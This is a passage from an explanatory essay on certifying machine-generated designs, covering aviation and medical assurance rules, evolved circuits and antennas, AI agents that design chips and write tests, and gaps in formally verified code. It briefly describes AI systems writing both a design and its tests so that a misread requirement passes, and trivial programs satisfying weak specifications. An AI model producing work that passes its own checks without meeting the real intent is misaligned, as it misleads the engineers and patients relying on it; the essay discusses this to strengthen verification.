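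Designs that machines produce need similar care. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports on language models that turn written descriptions into SysML, a formal notation for describing systems. On the first attempt, 309 of 604 results passed a conformance check. After the models revised their work in response to the errors, all 604 passed, which supports the claim that the failure rate is below about 0.5%, at 95% confidence. The paper limits this claim to similar prompts and the same mixture of four models.

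Even that limit may be too optimistic. Since 604 is four times 151, the four models presumably ran on the same 151 prompts. If prompts that are easy for one model tend to be easy for the others, the evidence could be worth little more than 151 independent trials, which would support a limit of only about 2%. Both figures are limits on how often the process fails to produce a model that passes the check. To find out how often a passing model misdescribes the system, someone would have to compare a sample of passing models with what the writers of the descriptions meant.

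## What certification rules require people to know about a design

Nobody can test a flight control computer for hundreds of thousands of years, so aviation authorities also ask for evidence about what is inside it and how engineers designed it. RTCA, an American standards body, describes most of this evidence in two documents, DO-254 for airborne electronic hardware and DO-178C for airborne software. Neither is law, but the FAA accepts them as a way to show that a design complies with its regulations.

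A firm needs more evidence when a failure could do more harm. Level A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, and level D is for those whose failure would have minor effects. Boeing rated MCAS activating by mistake as a "major" failure, which normally leads to level C. Underestimating a hazard therefore also reduces scrutiny of the design.

### Simple and complex hardware

The FAA's *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022) explains how to apply DO-254 to custom chips, which firms design or program for themselves. It classes a chip as simple only if tests and analyses together can ensure that it works correctly under all foreseeable conditions, with no anomalous behaviour, and as complex otherwise. DASA, Australia's military aviation regulator, also bases the distinction on how feasible it is to cover the hardware's behaviour with tests and analyses.

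Very few chips are simple enough for testing to cover every case. The output of a chip without memory depends only on its present inputs, and each extra on-off input doubles the number of cases. Each bit of memory also doubles the number of cases, since the same inputs can give different results depending on what the chip has stored. The table assumes a rig that checks a million cases a second.

| On-off inputs plus bits of memory | Cases | Time to test them all |
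|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 million | 1 second |
| 32 | 4.3 billion | 72 minutes |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 13 days |
| 50 | 1.1 quadrillion | 36 years |
| 64 | 18 quintillion | 585,000 years |

Even a chip with 24 inputs and 40 bits of memory falls in the last row, and ordinary programmable chips have thousands of bits. These times are also underestimates, because the tester has to find a way to put the chip into each state of its memory.

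Analyzing a design can greatly reduce the number of test cases. Suppose a chip with 40 inputs and no memory consists of two blocks with 20 inputs each, and neither block affects the other. Testing the blocks separately takes about 2.1 million cases, or two seconds instead of the 13 days needed to test all 40 inputs together. This is why the FAA's criteria for simplicity include the independence of a chip's blocks, along with others such as the number of functions, interfaces and clocks.

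But a tester who sees only the pins can't tell whether the blocks are independent. The FAA therefore wants an assessment of the "design content" before a firm calls a chip simple, so even the least demanding process starts with examining the design. A tool could do some of this, such as searching for connections between the blocks. The FAA also warns that an item made entirely of simple items may itself be complex.

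After that, the rules for a simple chip require little more knowledge of the design. The firm has to define the chip's functions, verify them completely, control its versions and check that finished units match the design. For a complex chip, engineers must follow DO-254's full process of writing requirements, developing a conceptual design and then a detailed one, and checking each step. At levels A and B, reviewers trace the detailed design back to the requirements. At level C, they only have to show that the detailed design satisfies the firm's design standards.

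Certification relies on process mostly for historical reasons. Daw and Holloway write in *From Skepticism to Understanding* that standards prescribe particular processes because experience has shown that they produce sound products, even when nobody can prove this exhaustively. That is reasonable, but nearly all of the experience is with human designers. Reviews that are good at catching engineers' mistakes may be less good at catching those a machine makes.

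Even at level A, nobody understands every detail of a chip. Engineers describe what the chip does in a language that resembles program code. Software tools then turn the description into logic gates and decide where each gate goes, and no engineer could explain why the tools put a particular gate where they did. The FAA asks engineers to review the tools' reports and verify the chip's timing across variations in temperature, supply voltage and manufacturing. This check-only use is routine, and it works well here because the engineers' description specifies exactly what the gates have to do.

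### Designs bought from a supplier

The FAA acknowledges that the buyer of an off-the-shelf chip usually can't get its design data. Buyers have also lost some of their ability to test such chips, because functions that used to be in separate components, with connections a tester could probe, are now inside one package.

Firms can also buy a block of circuitry and build it into their own chip. The FAA wants documents that let the firm understand "all aspects" of the block's functions, modes and behaviour, plus a description of its architecture or design concept. The firm should find out the block's known errors, how the supplier verified it, and whether it has worked reliably in the same kind of use. The firm also has to disable the functions it doesn't need and make sure they don't interfere with the others.

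So the firm must understand thoroughly what the block does and roughly how it works, but needs to know very little about why it was designed that way. The FAA doesn't treat this as ideal, since it lists the buyer's incomplete knowledge of the internal design as a source of errors. At levels A and B, the firm may have to analyse which parts of the block could affect safety and add protection around them. It can usually also ask the supplier, whose engineers presumably understood the block when they designed it.

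### Tracing and coverage in software

Suppose the infusion pump's alarm program had to meet DO-178C at level A. Engineers would link each system requirement to software requirements, then to more detailed ones, and finally to lines of code. They could follow these links forwards to check whether they had forgotten a requirement, and backwards to find code that isn't needed to meet any requirement.

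Within seconds, a tool can list the lines of code that aren't linked to a requirement. But a link is only somebody's claim that the lines carry out the requirement. To confirm the claim, a person has to read the lines, or a proof tool has to compare them with the requirement written in mathematical notation. A person who reads the lines must understand how they work, but not how the whole program works.

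Engineers also measure structural coverage, which means how much of the code ran while they tested it against its requirements. At level C, the tests have to run every statement. At level B, every decision in the program must also come out both ways. At level A, the tests must show that each condition within a decision can change the result by itself. Say the alarm sounds if the pressure is high or there is air in the tube, unless a nurse has silenced it. These four tests are enough for level A:

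| Pressure high | Air in tube | Silenced | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Sounds |
| No | No | No | Quiet |
| No | Yes | No | Sounds |
| Yes | No | Yes | Quiet |

The top two rows differ only in pressure, the middle two only in air, and the first and last only in silencing. There are only eight possible combinations here, so the reduction in tests is small. With 20 conditions, 21 tests could be enough, while testing every combination would take more than a million.

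Coverage is most informative when some of the code doesn't run. Random tests would almost certainly miss the 32-bit number in the earlier maintenance-mode example, but a coverage tool would report after the first test that a branch hadn't run. Someone must then decide whether the tests are inadequate, a requirement is missing, the code is left over and should be deleted, or the firm has deliberately disabled it in this version. Making that decision often requires knowing why the branch was written, even though the tool can find it without anyone understanding the design.

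Coverage can't reveal code that is missing. The pump that stays silent when its tube slips off the needle could pass every test in the table and reach full coverage. Similarly, for hardware, the FAA doesn't accept coverage as a measure of whether the tests against requirements are complete or effective.

### Unintended functions and derived requirements

Tracing and coverage are the main ways of finding unintended functions, but such a function can come from code that is properly linked to a requirement and has run many times. In 2015, the FAA warned that the Boeing 787's generator control units could all shut off power at once if they had been on continuously for 248 days, because a counter in their software would overflow. A signed 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second overflows after 248.6 days. A requirement may well have called for the counter, and every test would have run it. Someone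 who knew the counter's size could have predicted the problem with simple arithmetic, and a tool that checks for overflows could have found it without any information about the counter's purpose.

Derived requirements need more human judgement. The pump's pressure limit, for example, exists only because the engineers chose to detect blockages by pressure. Under DO-178C, developers pass requirements like this to the people responsible for the safety assessment. They can then work out, before the pump is used on a patient, that the limit would delay detection of a blockage by half an hour for a newborn receiving 1 mL an hour.

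A tool can list requirements that don't trace to anything higher, but deciding whether one is dangerous requires knowing the mechanism and the ward. Computers can do parts of this, such as calculating the delay, if someone has described the pump and its surroundings well enough. A human team knows it decided to use pressure and can write down the requirements that follow from that decision. If a machine delivers a finished design without recording its decisions, there is no list of derived requirements to pass on, and somebody has to reconstruct it from the design before anyone can assess those requirements.

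### Trusting a tool or checking its output

Engineers already use tools to write, translate and test code. Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. To qualify a tool, engineers collect evidence that it does its job correctly. How much they need depends on what could go wrong. Qualifying a program that generates level A code takes about as much work as developing level A software. Qualifying a verification tool that can miss errors but can't introduce them usually takes much less.

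Firms rarely qualify their compilers, which translate source code into instructions for the computer. Instead, they test the translated program each time. At level A, if the compiler adds instructions that engineers can't trace to the source code, they have to verify those too.

The FAA applies the same choice to hardware tools. An independent check has to cover all the errors the tool could introduce into the design or fail to detect. A good track record can support the case for a design tool, but can't replace the rest of the assessment. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) extends the principle to AI. An AI tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. Otherwise, people who rely on the output should qualify the tool to a level that suits the risk.

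Qualifying a tool once is attractive for a firm that will use it on fifty projects, as long as the tool stays the same. This looks unrealistic for a current language model that writes code, because nobody has detailed requirements that could be traced to the model's billions of parameters, and its supplier may replace it within months. A firm would have to check the model's output instead.

People who check the code have to understand it. If another program checks it and nobody verifies that program's output, the program needs qualification, but it may be far smaller than the model. For example, checking a school timetable for clashes is much easier than writing one, so the checker can be short enough to read in an afternoon. But a checker finds only the faults it looks for, so one that looks only for clashes could pass a timetable that gives the youngest children five hours of mathematics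 on Monday.

### The FDA on testing

The medical rules require less detailed knowledge of a program's structure, but they don't rely on testing alone. The FDA deliberately extends software validation beyond its strict definition to include planning, traceability and version control. A device maker that buys software must assess whether the developer's work was adequate for the intended use. The FDA notes that such software may have many capabilities, only a few of which the device needs. The unneeded ones are obvious places to look for unintended functions.

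The FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) repeats that testing alone is often insufficient. It covers software that firms use to make medical devices or keep quality records, including AI tools, but not the software in the devices. The FDA wants firms to match their effort to the risk and to focus on preventing defects during development.

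The FDA mostly asks firms for other evidence in addition to tests, and doesn't require them to understand the code. A firm that rents software over the internet usually can't read the code, and the FDA lets it draw on validation work by the developer or cloud provider. The firm can also use unscripted testing, in which testers explore the software without fixed steps, and continuous monitoring once the software is in use.

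### Intent, correctness and innocuity

Rules like DO-178C tell engineers which activities to carry out, and these may not suit a new kind of product. In 2015, the FAA brought together experts to find a more general basis for approval. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, explains the three properties they settled on, though his account isn't official guidance:

- **Intent:** the written record of what the product should do is correct and complete compared with what stakeholders want.
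- **Correctness:** the product does what the record calls for under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the record doesn't require has no unacceptable impact.

Showing intent is roughly what aircraft engineers call validating requirements, and showing correctness is verification. Innocuity concerns anything else in the product.

Holloway imagines an infallible oracle called Quinn. If Quinn says a product has all three properties, a regulator can approve it without knowing how anyone built it, or even what the properties mean. Real regulators have no Quinn and can almost never be certain that a product has the properties, so they need insight into its development. On this view, understanding provides evidence that a product is acceptable but isn't part of what makes it acceptable.

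Innocuity is usually the hardest of the three to establish with black-box tests. Testers can ask stakeholders whether the record matches what they want, and can test a sample of the behaviour it describes. But no requirement describes the extra parts, so testers don't know how many there are or what would activate them. Holloway says products have extra parts because firms reuse items and need only some of their functions, and because design decisions lead to derived requirements.

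The ranking is not Holloway's, and Daw and Holloway mention a case that doesn't fit it, a neural network that estimates the health of a battery in an aircraft recorder's backup power supply. The team couldn't fully demonstrate intent or correctness because the data didn't fully represent real use, but it did establish innocuity. A likely explanation is that an impact is "unacceptable" only if it compromises the safety assessment, and this was a level D application. If no output of a component could do serious harm, people don't have to find every function inside it. Limiting what a component can affect is therefore often a good substitute for understanding it, though it won't help much with a component that flies the aircraft.

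The properties are weak on intent. They include the assumption that stakeholders know enough to express what they want, which an applicant has to state but not justify.

Holloway's colleagues also tried to write criteria for judging whether a product has the properties, but these proved deficient in case studies in 2018. Applicants now have to give an explicit argument. Daw and Holloway stress that with new technology the applicant must also justify the argument's goals, because nobody has agreed on them yet. They advise against automating such arguments too early, because applicants and reviewers first need to work out what reasoning is sufficient and where an argument might fail. Someone therefore has to understand the argument, even if nobody fully understands the design.

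### Learned components

Neither tracing nor coverage works for neural networks. A simple network may use the same few lines of code for every input, multiplying numbers, adding them up and replacing negative results with zero. A few tests could run every line and reveal almost nothing about how the network behaves in fog. Its behaviour depends on numbers set during training, and engineers can't link any one of them to a requirement. EASA concludes that a model's behaviour can't be separated from its data and learning process, so it asks how engineers selected and labelled the data and whether the data represent the conditions of use.

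The severity of the problem depends on what engineers can compare the network with. Daw and Holloway describe a collision avoidance network that imitates a table of decisions engineers had already validated. The case for it combined formal verification with safety nets that operate during flight. No such table exists for a network that guides landings from camera images, so the argument for that network relied on the quality of the training data, measured performance, and a way of detecting images unlike those in the training set.

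EASA's rules for AI were still proposals in September 2026. It had published a general set of specifications on 10 November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. A second proposal was due in 2026 (AIN, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, 2025), and Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that it will connect the general framework to existing aviation rules. In June 2026, EASA also released a draft third issue of its technical guidance, with comments due by 12 August. The draft covers more kinds of AI, and operations in which the human user may be absent (EASA, 2026).

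EASA uses "explainability" to mean giving users, organisations and authorities the information they need to understand a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. How much they need depends on the risk and the situation. They mainly need to understand how the system behaves, and a firm could explain much of that without knowing how the network's numbers produce a particular answer. EASA's 2024 guidance deals separately with explanations for developers and accident investigators, who need more detail than a pilot with ten seconds to act.

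*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA sets objectives without specifying the tools or processes for meeting them. Firms can therefore use better methods as they appear, but early applicants will have to negotiate what counts as an adequate explanation.

The industry standard is at a similar stage. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) set out what a standard for machine learning would need. SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, then drafted one together as ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments until mid-September of that year. Committee slides from August 2025 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gave 31 December 2026. Anyone planning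 to use the standard should check that they have a published version and not the consultation draft.

The FDA has more experience with learned components in use, having authorised over 1,000 AI-enabled devices by January 2025. In draft guidance that month, it asked firms to describe a device's model and data, report its performance for different groups of patients, and tell users about its limitations. It did not require a full account of the model's inner workings for approval. The FDA also approves specified changes to a model in advance if the firm sets out how it will make and test them. The firm can then retrain the model within that plan without a new application.

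## Machine-generated hardware that works for reasons its makers do not know

Certification rules rely heavily on records of human design work, such as requirements, reviews and decisions. Some design programs produce almost no such records. An engineer writes a scoring rule, the program tries many candidates, and the candidate with the best score becomes the design. An evolutionary algorithm, for example, starts with random candidates, copies the better ones with small random changes, and repeats this for many generations. The scoring rule is in effect the specification, and the program can produce a design without a rationale for any of its features.

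### A circuit that tells two tones apart

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a field-programmable gate array, a chip with logic cells that software can rewire. The circuit had to give a steady 5 volts for one of two tones, 1 kHz and 10 kHz, and 0 volts for the other. The algorithm could use a 10 × 10 corner of the chip's cells, configured by 1,800 bits. The circuit had no clock or external components to time the tones against, and many people thought the task was impossible. A signal passes through a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while the slower tone repeats once a millisecond, which is at least 200,000 times as long.

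The program loaded each of 50 candidates onto the real chip and played it ten half-second bursts, five of each tone. The score was:

F = (1/10) × |k₁A − k₂B|

Here A and B are the output voltages added up over the 1 kHz and 10 kHz bursts. The bars allow either tone to give the high output. Thompson chose the constants k₁ and k₂ so that a circuit that merely connected its input to its output would score zero. Without them, small measurement errors gave these useless circuits a positive score, and the search got stuck on them. At five seconds per candidate, 5,000 generations of 50 candidates take about two weeks.

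By about generation 4,100, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. Thompson then forced cells to a constant output to find out which ones mattered. He could do this to all but 32 of the 100 without changing the circuit's behaviour. Several of those 32 had no connected path to the circuit's output, yet forcing one of them disrupted the circuit badly. Thompson suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the power wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

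The circuit worked perfectly over the 10 °C range, centred on 31.2 °C, to which it had been exposed during the search. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone kept dropping briefly to zero. When he cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for the 1 kHz tone kept jumping briefly to 5 volts. He thought it unreasonable to expect it to work over a wider range, since the circuit could only measure time by the behaviour of its own parts, which varies with temperature.

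Moving the design to another part of the same chip lowered its score by about 7%. Another candidate from the same population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The original circuit also performed worse on a different chip of the same model.

Investigators later explained much of the circuit, including how it turns a tiny initial difference into a steady output and how the unconnected cells alter the delicate timing of nearby signals. They could not explain how it measures time. While the input is high, every feedback loop settles into a fixed state within about 20 nanoseconds, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input going low, the output shows whether the pulse was long or short. The investigators couldn't find where the chip stores the length of the pulse. They guessed that stray electrical charge was involved, but neither a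 simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the effect.

An unclocked circuit can work for a long time and then suddenly change its behaviour, which a five-second test would miss. Even this partial explanation let the investigators conclude that such a change was very unlikely here, because the circuit returns to the same settled state in every cycle of the input.

### An antenna for three small satellites

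Linden, Hornby and colleagues evolved an antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission, which launched three small satellites to study how solar activity affects Earth's magnetic surroundings. Engineers could check in a test chamber whether the antenna met the specification. Its signal had to be at least as strong as that of an ideal antenna that radiates evenly in all directions, at angles of 40 to 80 degrees from its axis. It could reflect only about 1% of the power at its transmitting frequency, 8,470 MHz, and 4% at its receiving frequency, 7,209 MHz. The specification gives these limits as ratios, 1.2 and 1.5. The antenna also had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit in a cylinder about 15 cm high and wide.

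The program scored candidate antennas in a simulator by multiplying penalties for reflected power and for weak signals in the required directions. The first search, which SpaceNews reported took about ten hours, produced an antenna with four identical bent arms. Engineers had begun testing it for flight when the mission moved to a lower orbit. The new orbit also required a signal at least a third as strong as the ideal one within 40 degrees of the antenna's axis.

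The four-arm antenna still met its old specification but not the new requirements. The engineers knew that the symmetry of a four-arm design cancels the signal along its axis, so they set the program to search for a single-arm design instead. They also ruled out branches, which had been hard to build accurately, and penalised uneven signals because the satellites spin about 40 times a minute. They had a new antenna in less than a month. Tests in a chamber at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center confirmed that it met the new requirements, and it flew on 22 March 2006.

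On a mock-up of the spacecraft, a pair of the contractor's conventional antennas reached 38% efficiency, and a pair of evolved antennas reached 93%. Linden and colleagues call the evolved shape unusual and doubt that an expert would have produced it, but they don't call it unexplained. Although nobody could give a separate reason for every bend, an engineer could change a bend in the simulator and see the effect.

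### Radio chips and processors

Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues at Princeton described a related method for designing high-frequency radio chips in *Nature Communications* in 2024. A designer specifies properties such as how much of a signal should pass between two connections over a band of frequencies. A neural network trained on simulated metal patterns predicts these properties much faster than a full simulation, and a search program uses the predictions to find a suitable pattern within minutes. The group also built chips and measured them. Many of the patterns look random, and Sengupta has said that people can't really understand them.

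When this method searches a great many patterns, it tends to find ones whose performance the network overestimates, a risk the antenna search didn't have. Engineers therefore need to check the selected pattern with a full simulation and then on a real chip.

In *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification*, Mohammed (2025) had language models design simple processors. An AI agent broke each processor into components, wrote the code and tests for them, and proposed repairs when tests failed, subject to an engineer's approval. The specification was a "blueprint" listing the components and their connections, which the agent could write itself. Its early blueprints often left out the instruction set or contradicted themselves.

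The agent wrote individual components well, but tests of whole processors always revealed critical failures. In one case, the part that decodes instructions and the part that carries them out used different codes for the same instruction. In another, repairing a missing file exposed mismatched data widths in several components. An engineer had to help resolve these problems. One processor eventually ran on a programmable chip, while the other got only as far as synthesis, the step that turns code into logic gates.

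The table sets out how the four cases differ:

| Design | Specification | Search | Main checks | What remained unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's circuit | A score for separating two tones | Evolution on a real chip | Bursts of tone, then trials at other temperatures and positions | How it measures time |
| ST5 antenna | Limits on signal strength, reflection, size and weight | Evolution in a simulator | Chamber tests, a mock-up and flight | Why it has each particular bend |
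| Princeton radio chips | Target signal properties | Search guided by a neural network | Simulation, and measurements on chips | Why a particular pattern works |
| Mohammed's processors | A blueprint, sometimes written by the agent | Code generation and repair | Tests of components and of whole processors | Little, since engineers can read the code |

Mohammed's processors were the easiest to read, but they failed when the agent combined the components. An unfamiliar appearance is therefore a poor guide to a design's reliability.

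### Why measurements were enough for the antenna

Neither the antenna nor the tone circuit came with a rationale, in the sense used earlier. But the antenna's engineers understood its mechanism in general terms, because the equations for electric currents in a bent wire are well known and their simulator could solve them. The simulator's predictions also had a good record. When Linden and colleagues designed another antenna, for a communications satellite, they found that laboratory measurements agreed well with the simulation.

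Thompson explains that nobody could do the same for his circuit because a designer would need equations for the interactions between every piece of metal, oxide and silicon on that part of the chip. The chip's makers intended its cells to act as logic gates, and the usual digital model treats them as such. But the search could use any transistor behaviour, including what the digital model leaves out.

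Small differences between chips can therefore matter. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, loaded the same hand-made oscillator onto four chips of one model, under the same room conditions. Its frequency ranged from 9.365 MHz on the slowest chip to 9.912 MHz on the fastest, a difference of almost 6%. A circuit that gets its timing from the exact properties of one chip may not tolerate such variation, which a normal digital design allows for.

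The antenna also had few ways to interact with its surroundings. It received power at one end and radiated into space, and the main complication was the nearby spacecraft, which the engineers included in their mock-up. Thompson's circuit had even fewer intended connections, one input and one output, but temperature and cells that weren't connected to it also affected it. Because it had only 100 cells, it might still look like what DO-254 calls simple hardware.

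An interface that nobody intended is especially hard to test because it won't appear on any list of inputs. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) describes a circuit that an evolutionary program had designed to oscillate at a chosen frequency. The circuit contained no oscillator and worked as a radio, relaying a signal from a nearby computer to the measuring equipment. Repeated tests on that bench could have given the same good result as long as that computer stayed on.

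The antenna's range of use was also easier to cover. Its revised scoring rule used directions five degrees apart, at 19 angles from the axis and 72 around it. That makes 1,368 directions at each frequency, and the simulator could check them all. For an antenna of this size, signal strength usually changes over several degrees or more, so it was unlikely to differ much between neighboring checked directions. Here too, engineers relied on knowing how the product works to decide which cases they could treat as nearly the same.

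Thompson tested only two tones during the search, but the circuit also worked well with others. The output stayed at 5 volts for every tone he tried above 4.5 kHz and at 0 volts for those below 1.6 kHz. It was much less clear which other conditions he should have varied. Temperature was an obvious choice, but position on the chip matters only for a circuit that relies on details digital designers ignore.

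As a remedy, he proposed evolving circuits on about ten chips at once, from separate batches and at different temperatures and supply voltages. This would probably produce more robust circuits, but success on those ten chips would be weak evidence about others, because the program would have selected the circuit for working on those ten. An engineer would need to try the circuit on new chips. By the same arithmetic as in the nurses' trial, ten successes on new chips chosen at random would show with 95% confidence only that the circuit works on at least 74% of chips. A firm could instead test every unit before selling it, but the firm would still have to know which conditions to test.

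The antenna project needed only a few antennas, so engineers could measure each flight antenna individually. This made manufacturing differences much less worrying than they would be in a mass-produced design.

### Designs that reviewers don't recognise

Language models may soon produce many more unfamiliar designs. *Academia x Industry* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a September paper by academics and Meta engineers, considers what this would mean for chip design. A reviewer of a human design can follow the reasons for it, compare it with known layouts and draw on years of experience. If an AI agent is rewarded only for correct results, speed, low power and small area, nothing pushes it towards designs that people can interpret. The paper warns that a correct design may then follow no recognisable pattern, leaving reviewers without their usual grounds for trusting it.

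Lee and colleagues don't test this in an experiment, but they report that students and designers already sometimes can't explain why an AI-generated solution works. They suggest that designers learn to write thorough checks that can catch new kinds of failure, and to provide summaries that explain the design. The checks seem more valuable than the summaries. ST5's engineers accepted an unfamiliar antenna because they had a good model and good measurements. A summary helps when it leads to something reviewers can check, but a plausible one could also make them less careful.

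Recognising a design reassures a reviewer, but it also helps them decide what to test. Someone who recognises an ordinary oscillator knows how oscillators fail, and will think to test it hot, cold and on a weak power supply. A reviewer will think of far fewer such tests for an unfamiliar design, so thorough checks are hardest to write where they are most needed.

One solution is to let the program make strange choices, but only within rules that keep the usual models valid. Thompson notes that human designers divide a circuit into parts and restrict how the parts affect one another, because otherwise they couldn't understand the whole. In ordinary digital chips, a clock gives signals time to settle before the next step uses them. If an AI system's design follows this rule, engineers can use existing tools to compare its logic with a reference and check its timing, even if the arrangement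 of gates looks absurd. Lee and colleagues recommend using such checks as rewards for AI agents, because the checks are exact and don't need human judges.

A firm that follows these rules gives up some designs, perhaps including any as small as Thompson's 32-cell circuit. For most products that would be a good trade, since a few extra cells are usually much cheaper than finding out how an unclocked circuit keeps time. The Princeton chips are a harder case because a good simulation of their metal patterns doesn't show how the whole chip will behave. The patterns obey well-known equations, but the transistors connected to them are more complicated.

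Even an exact check needs a correct reference, and an AI system may write the reference too. Lee and colleagues have seen many cases in which AI generated both the design and its tests, although the two are normally kept separate. If one system misreads a requirement, it may build the misreading into both, and the design will then pass its tests.

### Tests made from the design documents

Goli, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDV*, try to avoid part of this problem. Their system generates test suites for chip designs from each design's code, a plain-language description and a register map. The map lists the addresses, starting values and permitted operations of registers, the small storage locations through which software controls the chip.

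A language model plans and writes the tests, but the expected values for register checks come from a software copy of the register map. For example, a test writes several patterns to a register, reads them back and compares the results with the expected values. The system discards tests that keep crashing. It then finds parts of the code that no test has run and has the model write more tests for them, for up to five rounds.

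Goli and colleagues tested AgentDV on nine designs with three language models. With the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a run took about 150 seconds and cost about 11 cents. On average, 81% of the tests that got through the crash check passed on designs the paper treats as correct, and the suites ran 74.5% of the lines of code. Without AgentDV, the same model never produced a working suite in a single attempt.

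These results are weak evidence of how well the suites find faults, because the paper doesn't report planting faults and counting how many the tests caught. The pass rate also depends on the designs being correct. On one design, for computing message authentication codes, 64% of the tests failed, and the paper's measure counts this against the suite. On a new design, someone would have to find out whether the same failures came from bad tests, a faulty chip or an error in the map.

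All three models' test suites covered over 93% of the branches in a small encryption block but only about 37% of the lines. They tested the registers but never completed an encryption, which requires a test to load a key and a message, start the engine, wait and read the result. Goli and colleagues acknowledge this limit and plan to add such sequences.

Taking expected values from the map is better than letting the language model guess them. If the map gives a register a starting value of 60 and the chip starts it at 50, the test will fail, and engineers will find the discrepancy. But the test can't show that 60 was the right number. Suppose the register holds the pressure limit for the infusion pump's alarm, and a ward for newborns needs a limit of 20. If both the map and the chip have 60, every test passes. (These values are invented.)

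More tests from the same map won't reveal the error, because they all compare the chip with the same wrong number. Engineers have to get the expected value from another source. For the encryption block, the published standard includes worked examples with a key, a message and the correct result, so engineers can find errors in the design documents as well as in the chip. No standard can specify how long a particular newborn can go without a drug, so for the pump's pressure limit they have to ask the people who run the ward.

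## Machine-written code that passes tests and proofs

Staff on a newborn ward can say how long a patient can go without a drug, but they probably can't check a thousand lines of pump software that a language model wrote. If the model also proves that its program meets a specification, and a computer checks the proof, people can read the specification instead of the code. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (Alenezi, 2026) concludes that once people delegate the coding, the specification becomes the main place for engineering judgement.

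### Reading the specification

*AlgoVeri* (2026) divides a verified program into a specification, an implementation and a proof. People don't have to read the proof, because a checking program rejects it if any step is wrong. They don't have to read the implementation either, at least for the properties in the specification, because the proof covers every permitted input, however strange the code looks. They do have to trust the checking program and understand the specification.

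Much of that meaning lies in the postconditions, which are statements that must be true of the program's result. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and writes this postcondition:

For all positions i < j in the output, output[i] ≤ output[j]

In other words, the numbers never go down. For the input [3, 1, 3], the right answer is [1, 3, 3], which meets the condition. The empty list also meets it, because it contains no pair of numbers that could be in the wrong order. A program that always returns an empty list therefore has a valid and very short proof, and the checker is right to accept it because the program satisfies the specification.

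The author forgot to require the same elements in the output as in the input. Some obvious ways of adding this still don't work:

| Condition added to "in order" | A wrong answer for [3, 1, 3] that still passes |
|---|---|
| None | [ ] |
| The output is as long as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| The same numbers appear in both, ignoring repeats | [1, 3] |
| Both of the above | [1, 1, 3] |
| Each number appears equally often in both | None |

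With the last condition, only one list is correct for each input. A hospital that used the program to sort patients by urgency might still be unhappy with it, because two equally urgent patients could come out in either order, and the ward may want whoever arrived first to stay first. Somebody would have to ask the nurses to find this out, because it isn't in the mathematics.

A reader can find the missing condition without seeing any code, by imagining the simplest program that would pass. But experts sometimes overlook such conditions. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements two lists have in common. It required the result to contain no repeats and only elements that appear in both lists. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but the empty list satisfied it because it didn't require the result to include all the common elements.

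### Errors in verified systems

Human experts left similar gaps before language models could write proofs. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs. Each keeps copies of the same data on several computers, and the copies must stay consistent even when a message is lost or a machine fails.

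The team found 16 bugs. None was in the protocols, the rules the computers use to coordinate, although the team spent more than eight months looking there. Mature systems without proofs have many protocol bugs, so the proofs were evidently effective.

Eleven of the bugs were at the interface between the proved code and the network, the disk or the computer's memory. Verdi's server, for example, relied on a single network read to deliver a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part arrived. It also deleted its old saved data before safely writing the new data, so a crash between the two steps lost both. These bugs were mostly false environment assumptions (D in the earlier account).

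Three bugs were in the verification tools. If IronFleet's proving program crashed, another tool failed to detect the error message and reported success, regardless of what the program under test did.

The last two were in specifications. IronFleet's specification left out the requirement to carry out each request exactly once, even if the network delivers it twice. The server did discard duplicates, but Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to stop it doing so, and the altered server still passed verification, though such a server could process a customer's payment twice. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and didn't count this requirement as part of the property they were proving. They added a comment to the code to make this clear.

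Three prototypes and 16 bugs are too small a sample to show how errors are distributed in general. But IronFleet's missing requirement is the same kind of error as the one in the sorting example, and specialists made it despite working carefully.

### Vericoding

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025) uses "vericoding" to mean having a language model write verified code from a formal specification. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Lean and Verus, which verifies Rust programs. Dafny and Verus find much of each proof automatically, while in Lean the model has to supply more of the steps.

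Nine models attempted several thousand of the tasks, usually with five tries each, and saw the checker's error messages between tries:

| Language | Best single model | At least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 68% | 82% |
| Verus | 31% | 44% |
| Lean | 18% | 27% |

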